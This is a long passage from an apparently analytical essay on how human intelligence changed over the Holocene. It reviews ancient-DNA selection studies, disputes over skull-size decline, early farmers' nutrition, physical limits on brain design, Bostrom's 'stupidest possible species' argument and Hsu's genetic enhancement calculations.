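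Hawks regards the new study as confirmation. His team had estimated that selection affected about one gene in seven, and the 3,800 cases that Akbari and colleagues project would be about one in six. The agreement is impressive, though both estimates are rough, and Akbari's covers only West Eurasia and a quarter as long a period.

The supply of new mutations can explain only part of what Akbari and colleagues found. At most a third of their cases fit a new mutation that has spread steadily since it arose. In the rest, the favoured variant had existed for far longer, so a change in conditions must have made it useful. The researchers also consider that selection may have been no more common than before, and that few variants ever reached everybody because selection coefficients kept changing.

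The mutation argument has little force for intelligence. More people would have produced plenty of new mutations, but almost none could have become common enough to change a cognition score noticeably. In a population of 100,000, a new mutation with an *s* of 1 per cent would take more than a thousand generations, or about 30,000 years, to reach a frequency of 10 per cent. The variants in a cognition score are common today and mostly under much weaker selection, so nearly all of them must have existed long before farming.

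### Farming, the Bronze Age or neither

Changed conditions are therefore the more promising explanation. One test is whether selection became stronger when conditions changed. The slope of 0.74 SD is an average over ten thousand years, so it cannot show this. Akbari and colleagues also estimated the trend in moving windows of 2,000 years. For intelligence, income and schooling, the trend was clear in the earlier windows and faded towards zero in the last two millennia. That fits poorly with the idea that medieval or modern life drove the increase, but the cause could still lie in the earlier millennia of farming, herding, metalworking and early states.

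Akbari and colleagues also tested whether selection was stronger in the Bronze Age, which began around 3300 BCE in this region, than in earlier periods. It was stronger for immune traits, by almost four standard errors, and for heart and metabolic traits. Larger settlements and closer contact with animals would explain both. For behavioural traits the difference was 1.96 standard errors, right at the usual threshold for significance, and for psychiatric and neurological traits it was slightly negative. The researchers made fourteen comparisons between periods across seven groups of traits, so chance alone would produce, on average, about 0.7 results as extreme as the one for behaviour.

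The earlier period in this comparison combines foragers with the first farmers, so the comparison cannot show whether selection increased when farming began. Some evidence suggests that the targets of selection changed. *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe*, a 2022 preprint, reports that none of the loci under selection in the Neolithic were found to be under selection again in later periods, except for immune genes in one region of the genome. But this finding concerns single variants with large effects, unlike the variants that affect intelligence.

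The timing therefore does not single out farming or the Bronze Age as the cause of the rise in cognition scores. Genomes more than 8,000 years old are the scarcest, and Akbari and colleagues say these would add the most power. A stronger test would track people who kept foraging through the same millennia. If their scores rose just as much, farming could not be the reason. Large samples of such people do not yet exist. Colbran and colleagues, for example, had 197 ancient genomes for all of Africa.

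## Brain size and health in early farmers' skeletons

Human brains may have been getting smaller while genetic variants linked to higher test scores were becoming more common. Skeletons also suggest that the first farmers' children ate worse and fell ill more often than foragers' children. Either change could have lowered individual ability, even as societies grew and accumulated knowledge.

### How much skulls have shrunk

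Anthropologists estimate a dead person's brain size from cranial capacity, the volume of the space inside the skull. Henneberg (1988), in *Decrease of Human Skull Size in the Holocene*, estimated cranial capacity for about 12,800 skulls from Europe, North Africa and nearby regions, dating from the late ice age to modern times. He used the skulls' outside measurements and allowed for their shape and thickness. Men's average capacity fell from 1,593 cubic centimetres (cc) in the Mesolithic, the last period of foraging in Europe, to 1,436 cc in modern times. Women's fell from 1,502 to 1,241 cc.

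On these figures, the gap between men's and women's averages more than doubled, from 91 to 195 cc, which is suspicious. Misidentifying the sex of ancient skulls would pull the two early averages together and could explain part of the increase. Henneberg suggested that skulls shrank as a side effect of the whole skeleton becoming lighter, not because selection had acted on the brain. He noted that this happened during the period of humanity's greatest intellectual achievements.

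DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size*, tried to date the change using 985 skulls covering ten million years, from fossil apes to recent humans. They fitted a line whose slope could change at certain dates. The line turned upwards 2.1 million years ago, rose less steeply from 1.5 million years ago, and turned sharply downwards 3,000 years ago, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 1,000 to 5,000 years ago. At the fitted rate, brains shrank by about 11 per cent over those 3,000 years.

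That date is far too late for the start of farming to be the cause, at least in Southwest Asia, where people had been farming for more than 6,000 years. DeSilva and colleagues instead suggest that individuals needed less brainpower once large societies stored knowledge and shared decisions. Brains use a lot of energy, so selection would favour smaller ones. They compare humans with ants, which also live in large groups, divide the work and in some species grow food. If they are right, the rise in societies' effective intelligence led to some loss of individual ability.

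### Why two teams disagree about the same skulls

Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, found no such drop in DeSilva's data. They pointed out that 578 of the skulls were from the last hundred years, while only 23 were from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period that mattered most. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, where complex societies arose at different times. Of the 578 recent skulls, 165 came from Australian hunter-gatherers and 307 from a Philadelphia collection that doesn't show which people had farmed.

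Villmoare and Grabowski left out the other species and averaged the remaining skulls by century, so each century counted once. They found no change point and no downward trend over the last 300,000 years or the last 30,000. The published slope, error and P value are almost the same for both periods, so one set may be a copying mistake. When they reanalyzed the original data without averaging, they again found the two ancient change points, but the third was not significant (P = 0.62).

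DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that averaging by century gives one odd skull as much weight as hundreds of ordinary ones. They removed the Philadelphia skulls, added modern ones from other collections, and found 15 more from the thinly covered period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. They then compared simple averages, which were 1,458 cc for the 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the Holocene and 1,304 cc for recent ones. A larger modern sample of 5,288 skulls averaged 1,349 cc. The researchers estimated that brains had shrunk by 100 to 150 cc.

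The reply is right about the averaging. Individual skulls vary by about 140 cc, so a century represented by one skull has a margin of error as large as the drop. Averaging also reduces hundreds of recent skulls, which would show a late drop best, to a single data point. Finding no change in these averages is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

But the reply does much less to support the date of 3,000 years ago. It reports a highly significant difference between skulls from before and after that date, but almost any dividing line in the Holocene would produce one, because the hundreds of recent skulls always fall on the same side. Comparing averages also cannot show that brains shrank in any one population. The ice-age skulls may come disproportionately from places where people were large. The reply reweights the modern skulls by each continent's population, which gives an average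 of 1,328 cc, but it does not do the same for the fossils.

Long series of skulls from one region, measured in one way, avoid much of this problem, as the magazine Discover points out. *Human brains have shrunk* lists several besides Henneberg's, including a series of 718 men's skulls from China in which capacity fell by 7.2 per cent between the Bronze Age and the present. These series make some shrinkage likely, though their dates for when it began differ. One study found a 10 per cent fall in East Asia and Australia. If Aboriginal Australians shared in that fall, farming cannot be the whole explanation, because they lived by hunting and gathering.

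### What a smaller brain would mean for ability

Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 samples totalling more than 26,000 people who had had brain scans and intelligence tests. The correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.24, so brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in IQ. The result depends on which studies one includes and how one combines them, so the researchers tried many reasonable combinations of studies and methods, which gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37.

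If the same relationship held through time, the change in average IQ would be

(loss in cc ÷ SD of cranial capacity) × correlation × 15

With an SD of 145 cc, the reported losses would work out as follows.

| Loss | Correlation 0.10 | Correlation 0.24 | Correlation 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cc | 1.0 IQ points | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 150 cc | 1.6 IQ points | 3.7 | 5.7 |

The middle estimates would roughly cancel the lower estimate of the genetic gain in West Eurasia, which is 2.5 points. But there are good reasons to doubt that a correlation among living people is a reliable guide to change over thousands of years.

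The correlation between brain size and IQ need not mean that larger brains cause higher scores. A well-fed child from a prosperous home may grow a larger brain and also get better schooling. The difference between men and women is another reason for caution. In Henneberg's modern sample, men's skulls are 195 cc larger than women's, which is more than men's skulls shrank during the Holocene. The formula for estimating IQ from brain size would put men almost 5 points ahead, but the two sexes have nearly the same average IQ, partly because test designers drop questions that favour one sex. The formula would also put Neanderthals, whose brains averaged 1,459 cc, ahead of the average person alive today.

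The Flynn effect is even clearer evidence that the formula doesn't hold over time. For larger brains to explain a gain of 28 IQ points in a century, the average brain would have had to grow by about 1,100 cc. Brains do seem to have grown a little. Charles DeCarli and colleagues (2024) scanned participants in a long-running health study in Framingham, Massachusetts, and found that people born in the 1970s had brains about 6.6 per cent larger than those of people born in the 1930s. Genes cannot have changed that much in forty years, so childhood conditions can alter brain size quickly. Such conditions may also explain part of the Holocene shrinkage, which would fit the lack of any sign of selection on brain volume in ancient DNA.

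Large people tend to have somewhat larger brains without being correspondingly cleverer, so if brains shrank only because bodies did, ability may have fallen little or not at all. People became about 5 kilograms lighter in the Holocene, which would account for only about 22 cc of the loss in brain size, according to a calculation by Hawks that DeSilva and colleagues cite. But the calculation relies on the relationship between brain and body size today, and would miss any wider change in growth of the kind Henneberg proposed. Cattle, pigs and other domestic animals also have smaller brains than their wild ancestors. Some researchers infer that humans domesticated themselves by excluding the most aggressive people, in which case the loss might reflect tamer behaviour rather than poorer reasoning.

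### Shorter farmers

In many regions, skeletons become shorter and show more signs of disease after farming arrives. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes this to a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine, and infections that spread more easily in permanent settlements. It also notes exceptions, including places where people became slightly taller for a while.

Migration can produce the same pattern. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that European foragers had high genetic scores for height and that the average score dropped sharply when farmers arrived. Europe's first farmers could therefore have been shorter than the foragers even if they had been just as well fed.

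Marciniak and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two causes. They used bones and DNA from 167 prehistoric Europeans to compare each person's actual height with the height predicted by their genes. Relative to earlier foragers, Neolithic people were 3.8 centimetres shorter than expected. In the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages, people gradually caught up.

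This is better evidence of poor childhood conditions than height alone, but it is not strong. When the researchers also adjusted for ancestry across the whole genome, the shortfall shrank to 2.8 centimetres and was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.12). They predicted height from a polygenic score, and researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from polygenic scores for height before.

Other studies suggest that the change was slow and varied from place to place. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, examined 407 adults from Central and Southeast Europe and described stunted growth among early farmers, followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found important changes among the first farmers of the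 central Mediterranean, but these were part of trends that ran for millennia before and after farming began, so at least some of the decline there may have had older causes.

Teeth and skulls can also show signs of childhood illness. Enamel stops forming properly during a severe illness or food shortage, which leaves a permanent groove in the tooth. Porous patches in the roof of the eye socket can be a sign of anaemia, though researchers dispute whether a shortage of iron causes them. These marks are hard to interpret because children who survive a long illness have them, but children who die quickly of an infection don't. More marks in a cemetery could therefore mean that the population was sicker or that more sick children survived.

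### Iodine, iron and infection

Height matters here only because whatever stunted farmers' growth may also have harmed their brains. Studies of living people show that this can happen.

The clearest case is iodine, which the body needs to make the thyroid hormones that guide brain growth before birth. A severe shortage during pregnancy can leave the child with a lifelong intellectual disability. Nico Bleichrodt and Marise Born (1994) combined 18 studies and found that groups short of iodine scored 13.5 IQ points lower than groups with enough. Places short of iodine are often poor and remote, so iodine may not explain the whole gap. But Michael Zimmermann and colleagues (2006) found evidence of a causal effect when they gave iodine or a placebo to iodine-deficient Albanian schoolchildren. After 24 weeks, the treated children did better on four of seven tests. Mild shortages seem to matter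 less. When researchers gave iodine to mildly deficient pregnant women in India and Thailand, the children developed no better than those whose mothers took a placebo.

Farming could have made iodine shortages more common. Seafood is rich in iodine, but crops contain only what they get from the local soil, and many mountain and inland soils have very little. Researchers can't tell from skeletons who lacked iodine, so nobody knows how many early farmers did.

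The argument about iron is similar, but the evidence is weaker. Cereals contain compounds that make iron harder to absorb, so people who ate mostly grain and little meat risked iron deficiency. Michael Low and colleagues (2013) combined trials in schoolchildren and found that iron supplements raised the IQ of anaemic children by about 4.6 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.2 to 8.9. A later trial with 3,300 infants in Bangladesh found no benefit for mental development.

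Malaria has a plausible link to farming, because cleared land and villages near water suit the mosquitoes that carry it. Chandy John and colleagues tested Ugandan children two years after cerebral malaria, the form that attacks the brain. About 26 per cent had a cognitive impairment, compared with 8 per cent of other children from the same community.

The experiment with the diet closest to that of early farmers took place in rural Guatemala. From 1969 to 1977, researchers gave young children a protein-rich drink in two villages where people lived mainly on maize and beans, and a sweet drink without protein in two others. As adults, those who had received the protein drink in their first years scored about a quarter of an SD higher in reading and non-verbal reasoning, equivalent to nearly 4 IQ points. Because the experiment covered only four villages, other differences between them could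 have contributed to the gap.

These results give only a rough idea of the possible harm. If a fifth of early farmers had lost 12 points from iodine deficiency and the rest had lost none, the average would have fallen by 2.4 points. If most had grown up as badly fed as the Guatemalan children who didn't get the protein drink, the loss might have been closer to 4 points. Foragers had infections and hungry seasons too, so farming accounts only for the additional harm. This damage would also have faded once children ate better, without any change in their genes.

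### Crabtree's hypothesis of genetic decline

Gerald Crabtree, a biologist at Stanford University, proposed a slower and more lasting harm in two articles in 2012 and 2013. In *Our Fragile Intellect*, he bets that an average Athenian of 1000 BCE would be among the brightest and most emotionally stable people we know, and he extends the bet to people from Africa, Asia or the Americas at that time. In his view, a forager who misjudged how to find food or shelter probably died along with his children. Farming communities, he argues, protected people from their mistakes, and crowding made resistance to disease more important than intelligence.

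He starts with the X chromosome. Males have only one copy, so a damaged gene has no spare. About 215 of its 818 genes can cause intellectual disability or emotional problems when damaged. A stricter count puts the share at about 10 per cent. Applying these two shares to all 19,586 human genes, he estimates that normal ability depends on roughly 2,000 to 5,000 of them.

Each gene acquires a harmful mutation about once in 100,000 generations. With 2,000 genes, a new harmful mutation would occur every 50 generations, and with 5,000, every 20. Over the 120 generations since 1000 BCE, a line of descent would accumulate between 2.4 and 6 of these mutations. Most would damage only one of a person's two copies of a gene, but Crabtree argues that further mutations within the developing brain could disable the other copy.

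The argument is weak because it assumes that these mutations stay in the population. In his reply, *Genetic entropy and the human intellect*, the geneticist Kevin Mitchell (2013) objected that selection keeps removing them. If, for example, one copy of a gene in 100,000 suffers harmful damage each generation, and carriers leave 1 per cent fewer children, damaged copies become more common only until they make up 1 in 1,000. Selection then removes them as fast as new ones appear. If farming halved the carriers' disadvantage, the share would rise to about 1 in 690 after 120 generations and eventually level off at 1 in 500.

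So weaker selection would do some harm, but the decline would eventually stop. The amount of harm depends on how much selection weakened, and Crabtree has no measurement of that. Kalinka, Kelava and Lewitus (2013), in *Our robust intellect*, doubt that it weakened much. Many of the genes also have other functions, such as controlling cell division, so damage to them would still reduce the number of surviving children. Foragers' brains probably evolved in large part to deal with other people, which farmers also had to do. Crabtree had already considered the point about other functions, and replied that many people with damaged copies survive and can have children.

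Kalinka and colleagues also think Crabtree's count of genes is too high, because the X chromosome has an unusually large share of genes active in the brain. They disagree with him about second mutations too. A hidden defect escapes selection as long as the healthy copy of the gene makes up for it. If second mutations in the brain expose the defect, its carriers do worse, and selection can remove it more easily. In their model, this makes fitness more heritable, whereas Crabtree expected second mutations to make intelligence less heritable.

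Crabtree could be right even though polygenic scores rose, because those scores add up common variants and his argument concerns rare, recent harmful mutations. He proposed comparing the genomes of many living people whose last common ancestors lived at different times during the past 5,000 years, to see whether harmful mutations had begun to build up faster. Ancient genomes could show this more directly, but most cover only selected sites or are too damaged for researchers to tell a rare mutation from an error in reading the DNA.

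## Physical limits of the human brain

The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over two million years, a change far larger than the shrinkage during the Holocene. In *Brain evolution in hominids* (2001), the neuroscientist Michel Hofman argued that this growth has "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence". He may be right that neurons cannot do much better. But brains may instead have stopped growing because bigger ones needed too much food for foragers to supply and caused too many deaths in childbirth. In that case, people with plentiful food and good hospitals could in principle have better brains than ours.

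### Longer wires and slower signals

A neuron sends its signals along its axon, a thin fibre. The brain's grey matter contains the cell bodies and their local connections. Its white matter consists of long-distance axons, many wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up the signal.

Larger brains need disproportionately more wiring. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, compared monkeys, apes and humans and found that doubling brain volume doubles the grey matter but multiplies the white matter, which contains the long-distance wiring, by about 2.4. White matter fills 9 per cent of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35 per cent of a human's. It would fill about half of a 3,000 cc primate brain. Such a brain would be 114 per cent larger than a 1,400 cc human brain, but its volume excluding white matter would be only about 68 per cent larger.

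Signals also have further to travel in a larger brain. At their top speed of 120 metres per second, they would cross a 15-centimetre brain in just over a millisecond. In a thin axon without insulation, a signal may travel at only half a metre per second and take 300 milliseconds. Thicker axons are faster, but the science writer Douglas Fox reports in *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011) that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up the signal by only about 40 per cent.

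If a brain doubled in volume and kept its shape, every distance in it would grow by 26 per cent. To deliver signals as quickly as before, a thin axon would have to be 59 per cent wider as well as 26 per cent longer, so it would take up 3.2 times as much space in a brain only twice as big. Myelinated axons gain more speed from extra width, so they would need less extra space, but a brain with more neurons would also need more axons.

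*Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity in the Human and Nonhuman Primate Brain* reports that larger primate brains have fewer long-range connections, so signals pass through more intermediate stops. Larger brains also divide into more specialised areas. Biologists used to see this division as a sign of intelligence, but the neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Fox that it may only be a way of coping with the shortage of connections.

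Hofman estimates that processing capacity would peak at a brain volume of about 3,500 cc, and that further growth would make the brain less efficient. That is two and a half times the size of a human brain, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that humans are nearly at the limit. Both can be true only if most of the extra volume would add very little processing capacity. The estimate is also a long extrapolation, because no living primate has a larger brain than ours.

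### Thinner wires and denser packing

A brain could instead fit more neurons into the same space, but human brains already pack them densely. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, but in primates nearly all neurons stay small. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, an updated version of Fox's article, humans have 86 billion neurons in a 1.4-kilogram brain, while a rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to have that many.

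Random noise limits how much thinner axons, the brain's wiring, could get. An axon fires when protein valves in its membrane, called ion channels, open and let charged atoms through. Heat alone can open a channel. In a thick axon one stray opening has no effect, because many channels must open together to start a signal, but a very thin axon has so few channels that one stray opening can make it fire.

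The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to be useful at a diameter of 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false signals a second, and would produce more than 100 if slightly thinner. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* found that axons wider than 500 nanometres conduct reliably. Stiffer ion channels would misfire less but take more energy to open.

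This is good evidence that evolution has little left to gain from shrinking the thinnest axons. Laughlin doubts there is a hard limit on the brain as a whole and expects diminishing returns instead. The biologist Gerhard Roth is more pessimistic. He points out that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains but the same basic circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory. To Fox, this suggests that the design has little room for improvement.

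Differences between living people suggest that the average brain is not wired as well as human biology allows. A 2009 study led by Martijn van den Heuvel found higher IQs in people whose brain areas communicate along shorter paths. Another study, of 29 people, linked faster communication to better working memory, the ability to hold several items in mind at once. Both findings are correlations, and the second sample is tiny, so the conclusion is tentative.

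### Energy and birth

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses 20 per cent of the energy the body spends at rest. For someone who uses 100 watts at rest, that is 20 watts. In newborns the share is 65 per cent. Most of the brain's energy goes on communication. Fox puts the proportion at four-fifths in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate that communication in the cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation.

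The brains of gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have 20 to 40 billion neurons and use about 9 per cent of the animals' energy. These apes may have to forage for eight hours a day to get enough food. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks human ancestors escaped this constraint by cooking, which releases more calories from the same food. She dates cooking to about 1.5 million years ago, but clear signs of regular fire use are much more recent.

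Doubling the number of neurons in the brain would take another 20 watts, or about 410 kilocalories a day. A forager in a lean season might have starved without those calories, but today a bowl of rice provides them. Energy needs therefore help explain why brains stopped growing, but they do not prevent better-fed people from supporting larger ones.

Larger brains also make childbirth harder, and as the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva told Barras (2024), feeding an infant with a growing brain is exhausting. Many anthropologists have thought that the mother's pelvis limits the size of a newborn's brain, because a wider pelvis might make walking less efficient. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that the mother's metabolism matters more, since late in pregnancy she is already using about as much energy as a person can sustain for months. Neither limit is strict. A newborn's brain is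 less than a third of its adult size, so a species could evolve larger adult brains through more growth after birth. Surgeons also now deliver about a fifth of the world's babies by caesarean section, which bypasses the pelvis.

### Ten bits per second

Measuring how fast people think is another way to look for a limit. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

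To measure the information rate of human behavior, researchers count how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that do not matter to the task. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Differences in how hard the typist strikes the keys do not count, because they do not change the text.

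Slow fingers cannot fully explain why people process information so slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder inspected his cube for 5.5 seconds, so he took in about 11.8 bits per second before he started to solve it.

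| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Tetris, high-ranking players | about 7 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

Estimates of how fast the brain processes information depend on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) estimates that speech runs at about 39 bits per second if one counts sounds, but only about 13 if one counts words. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates 3 to 4 bits per second for the mental control that selects what to attend to. The senses take in far more. The colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so roughly one bit in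 100 million affects what a person does.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and let them recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He accepts the estimate for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026) makes a similar point about the cube in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* Deciding which face to turn takes a few bits, while the grip, muscles and sense of touch handle a great deal of detail that the measure omits. Jiang also leaves open whether plans or meanings flow faster inside the brain than anyone can express them. Zheng and Meister call the feeling that they do an illusion, since people can choose among many thoughts but have only one at a time.

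Even the low rate of conscious thought is not evidence that neurons are at their limit. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, which is also the rate of conscious thought for the whole person. Zheng and Meister reject the explanation that neurons are too noisy, and suspect that thought is slow because the brain does one thing at a time. The earliest animals with nervous systems had to steer a single body in one direction, and human thought may have inherited this limit. A brain that could follow several trains of thought at once might do far more with the same kind of neurons.

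The measure is also a poor guide to the quality of thought. A mathematician who works for a month on a one-line proof produces far fewer bits per second than a fast typist copying nonsense verse.

### When evolution leaves improvements unmade

In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argue that evolution has not made people cleverer because a gain in one mental trait usually brings a loss elsewhere. Stimulants such as Ritalin tend to help people who find it hard to pay attention, but can make others perform worse. Too much focus keeps a person from noticing anything new. A stronger memory can also be harmful, as in post-traumatic stress disorder, where people suffer from memories they cannot get rid of.

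These examples suggest that attention and memory are near a good setting for most people, if everything else about the brain stays the same. They do not show that the whole brain is near its best. People who score above average on one kind of mental test usually do so on the others, and we would expect the opposite if mental traits mainly competed with one another. A healthier or better-built brain seems to be better at most things.

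Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to tell the two situations apart in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). They argue that anyone who suggests an enhancement should ask why humans have not already evolved that way. If there is no good answer, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. They give three kinds of good answer.

- Conditions have changed. A trait that cost too much in the past may be affordable now, as with the extra 410 kilocalories for a larger brain.
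- People want something other than what selection favours. Selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and a talent for mathematics may leave none.
- Selection could not get there. Living tissue cannot make some materials, such as steel. Other improvements would require a series of small steps, the first of which does harm. Still others have not had time to spread, and nobody carries all the genetic variants that raise ability.

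The heuristic undermines the general argument that the brain must be near its best because evolution has had so long to improve it, but it does not prove that any particular enhancement would work.

### Was there only just enough intelligence for civilisation?

Bostrom goes further in *Superintelligence*, writing that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that they fill that role because they got there first. If natural selection raises ability slowly, some species eventually reaches the minimum needed. If civilisation then follows quickly, selection has no time to raise ability much further, so the species that builds the first cities is only just clever enough to do so.

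The argument depends on how quickly civilisation followed. The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old, and farming began less than 12,000 years ago. The gap is about 10,000 generations, or one-seventh of the time in which the brain tripled in size. At the slower pace estimated from ancient DNA in West Eurasia, 2.5 IQ points per ten thousand years, ability would have risen by more than 70 points over that gap. There is no reason to think it did, but the gap is long enough for a species to evolve well past the minimum ability needed for civilisation.

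Geneticists date the first splits among the ancestors of living peoples to well over 100,000 years ago, and people from every branch can learn to farm, read and program computers. The simplest explanation is that the common ancestors already had most of the ability needed to invent farming, although learning to farm is easier than inventing it. The case that the earliest *Homo sapiens* were not yet able enough rests on their skulls, which were longer and lower than ours, and on ornaments such as shell beads, which became common only much later.

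*Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001), by Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger, offers a different explanation of the delay. The last ice age was dry, and the air contained only about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene. Low carbon dioxide slows plant growth. The climate also swung sharply, sometimes within decades. People need many generations to domesticate a crop and learn to live on it, and each swing would have ruined their progress. Once the climate settled, groups that farmed could support more people and displaced those that did not.

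Their hypothesis explains why farming began independently in so many places within several thousand years of the end of the ice age. It would be a strange coincidence if ability had crossed the same threshold independently in each of them. Foragers at Ohalo, a camp by the Sea of Galilee, were gathering wild cereals about 23,000 years ago and may have sown some, so people seem to have had the idea of farming long before it took hold.

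The previous warm period, from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, is harder to explain with the hypothesis. *Homo sapiens* already lived in Africa and visited the Levant, but nobody is known to have farmed, so a good climate was not enough. People may have lacked the ability, but they may equally have been too few or not yet had techniques such as grinding and storing seeds. Archaeologists cannot tell which of these explanations apply, for the same reason as in the hypothetical village.

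If climate caused most of the delay, Bostrom's claim that humans are near the minimum loses much of its support. Ability could have passed the minimum long before the Holocene, then levelled off where the extra food and harder births that a better brain required outweighed its benefits to a forager. Evolution since then changes little, because even the generous estimate of 8 IQ points for West Eurasia would put the first farmers only about half an SD below their descendants. There may also be no single minimum, because a species with less able members could make up for it with larger numbers or by copying one another better.

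Bostrom's broader point survives, however. Nothing in this history suggests that selection stopped because no better brain was possible.

### Neurons and computer chips

The limits that ion channels, food and the pelvis place on brains do not apply to thinking systems made of other materials. Bostrom lists several hardware advantages that machines have or could have.

| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
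| Speed of basic parts | neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | processors run at about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of signals | up to 120 metres per second | up to 300 million metres per second, with light |
| Number of parts | just under 100 billion neurons, inside a skull | can fill a warehouse or more |
| Working memory | four or five items | can be far larger |
| Endurance | tires within hours, declines after decades | can run continuously, with replaceable parts |

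Faster signals would also allow a larger brain. If signals travelled at the speed of light, Bostrom's limit on a brain's width would rise from 0.6 metres to 1,500 kilometres. Energy also constrains computers less than brains, since a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains.

Machines also exchange information faster. *Living Together* (2017) puts a computer's rate of communication at about a billion bits per second and a person's at about 100. Zheng and Meister's estimate for a person is lower still. They note that when programs play the video game StarCraft against people, organisers have to limit the programs to a rate of action that humans can match.

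Computer chips also have physical limits. Fox points out that when a transistor's features shrink below 10 nanometres, a single stray atom can make it behave unpredictably, much as a single ion channel can make a thin axon fire. But engineers can add more chips or start again with a different design, whereas evolution has to modify existing animals.

The ratios in the table exaggerate the machine's advantage in speed. A processor runs ten million cycles for every time a neuron fires, but a neuron may combine thousands of inputs each time, and billions of neurons work at once. Fast hardware also needs a good method. Fifty years ago, a pocket calculator was faster at arithmetic than any mathematician but could not do a mathematician's work.

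## How far selection could raise human intelligence

Human intelligence could rise without a new brain design. Nobody has all the existing genetic variants that raise intelligence, and if the effects of these variants add up, some combination of them would produce a person far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

### Hsu's argument

The physicist Stephen Hsu is the best-known advocate of this argument. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), he estimates that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence.

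Suppose *N* variants have equal effects, and the favourable version of each makes up half of all copies in the population. A person has two copies of each, so 2*N* in all, and each copy is like the toss of a coin. The average person has *N* favourable copies, with an SD of √(2*N* × ½ × ½), or √(*N*/2). Someone with all 2*N* has *N* more than average, which puts that person

*N* ÷ √(*N*/2) = √(2*N*)

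SDs above the mean. With 10,000 variants, that is about 141 SDs.

These SDs cover only genetic differences. If heritability is 0.5, the SD of IQ is √2 times as large, so the figure becomes 100 SDs, or 1,500 IQ points. Hsu's rougher calculation also gives 100 SDs. In *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, a popular version in Nautilus, he writes of IQs of around 1,000 but doubts that the scale means anything at that level. The most able of the 100 billion people who have ever lived would be expected to score only about 200.

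The absence of such people from history isn't evidence against the argument, because the chance of getting 20,000 heads in a row is about 1 in 10⁶⁰²⁰.

Assuming that every favourable version has a frequency of one half overstates the possible gain. Hsu's data suggest that the rarer version usually lowers ability, so most people already have most of the favourable ones. In his illustration, an average person carries 1,000 unfavourable variants and someone 3 SDs above average carries 900. That is about 33 variants per SD, so removing all 1,000 would gain about 30 SDs rather than 100.

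The number of variants is uncertain too. Hsu compared the DNA of several thousand people and found that pairs differed at about 40 more places for each SD of difference in ability, but the statistical noise was larger, between 50 and 100 places. The claim that there are thousands of variants is much safer, because a few variants with large effects would have been easy to find.

Hsu also makes the more modest claim that a person could be as far above the mathematician John von Neumann as von Neumann was above the average person. He guesses that von Neumann was 6 SDs above average, so such a person would be 12 SDs above average, which is below even the smaller estimate of 30.

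### Why nobody should expect 141 SDs

The calculation requires the effects of genetic variants to keep adding up. As evidence that they do, Hsu cites family resemblance, which rises roughly in proportion to shared genes. The IQs of identical twins raised together correlate at 0.82, those of full siblings at 0.47, and those of unrelated children adopted into the same family at 0.05. He also points out that sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of variants, so selection works mostly on variants that help independently.

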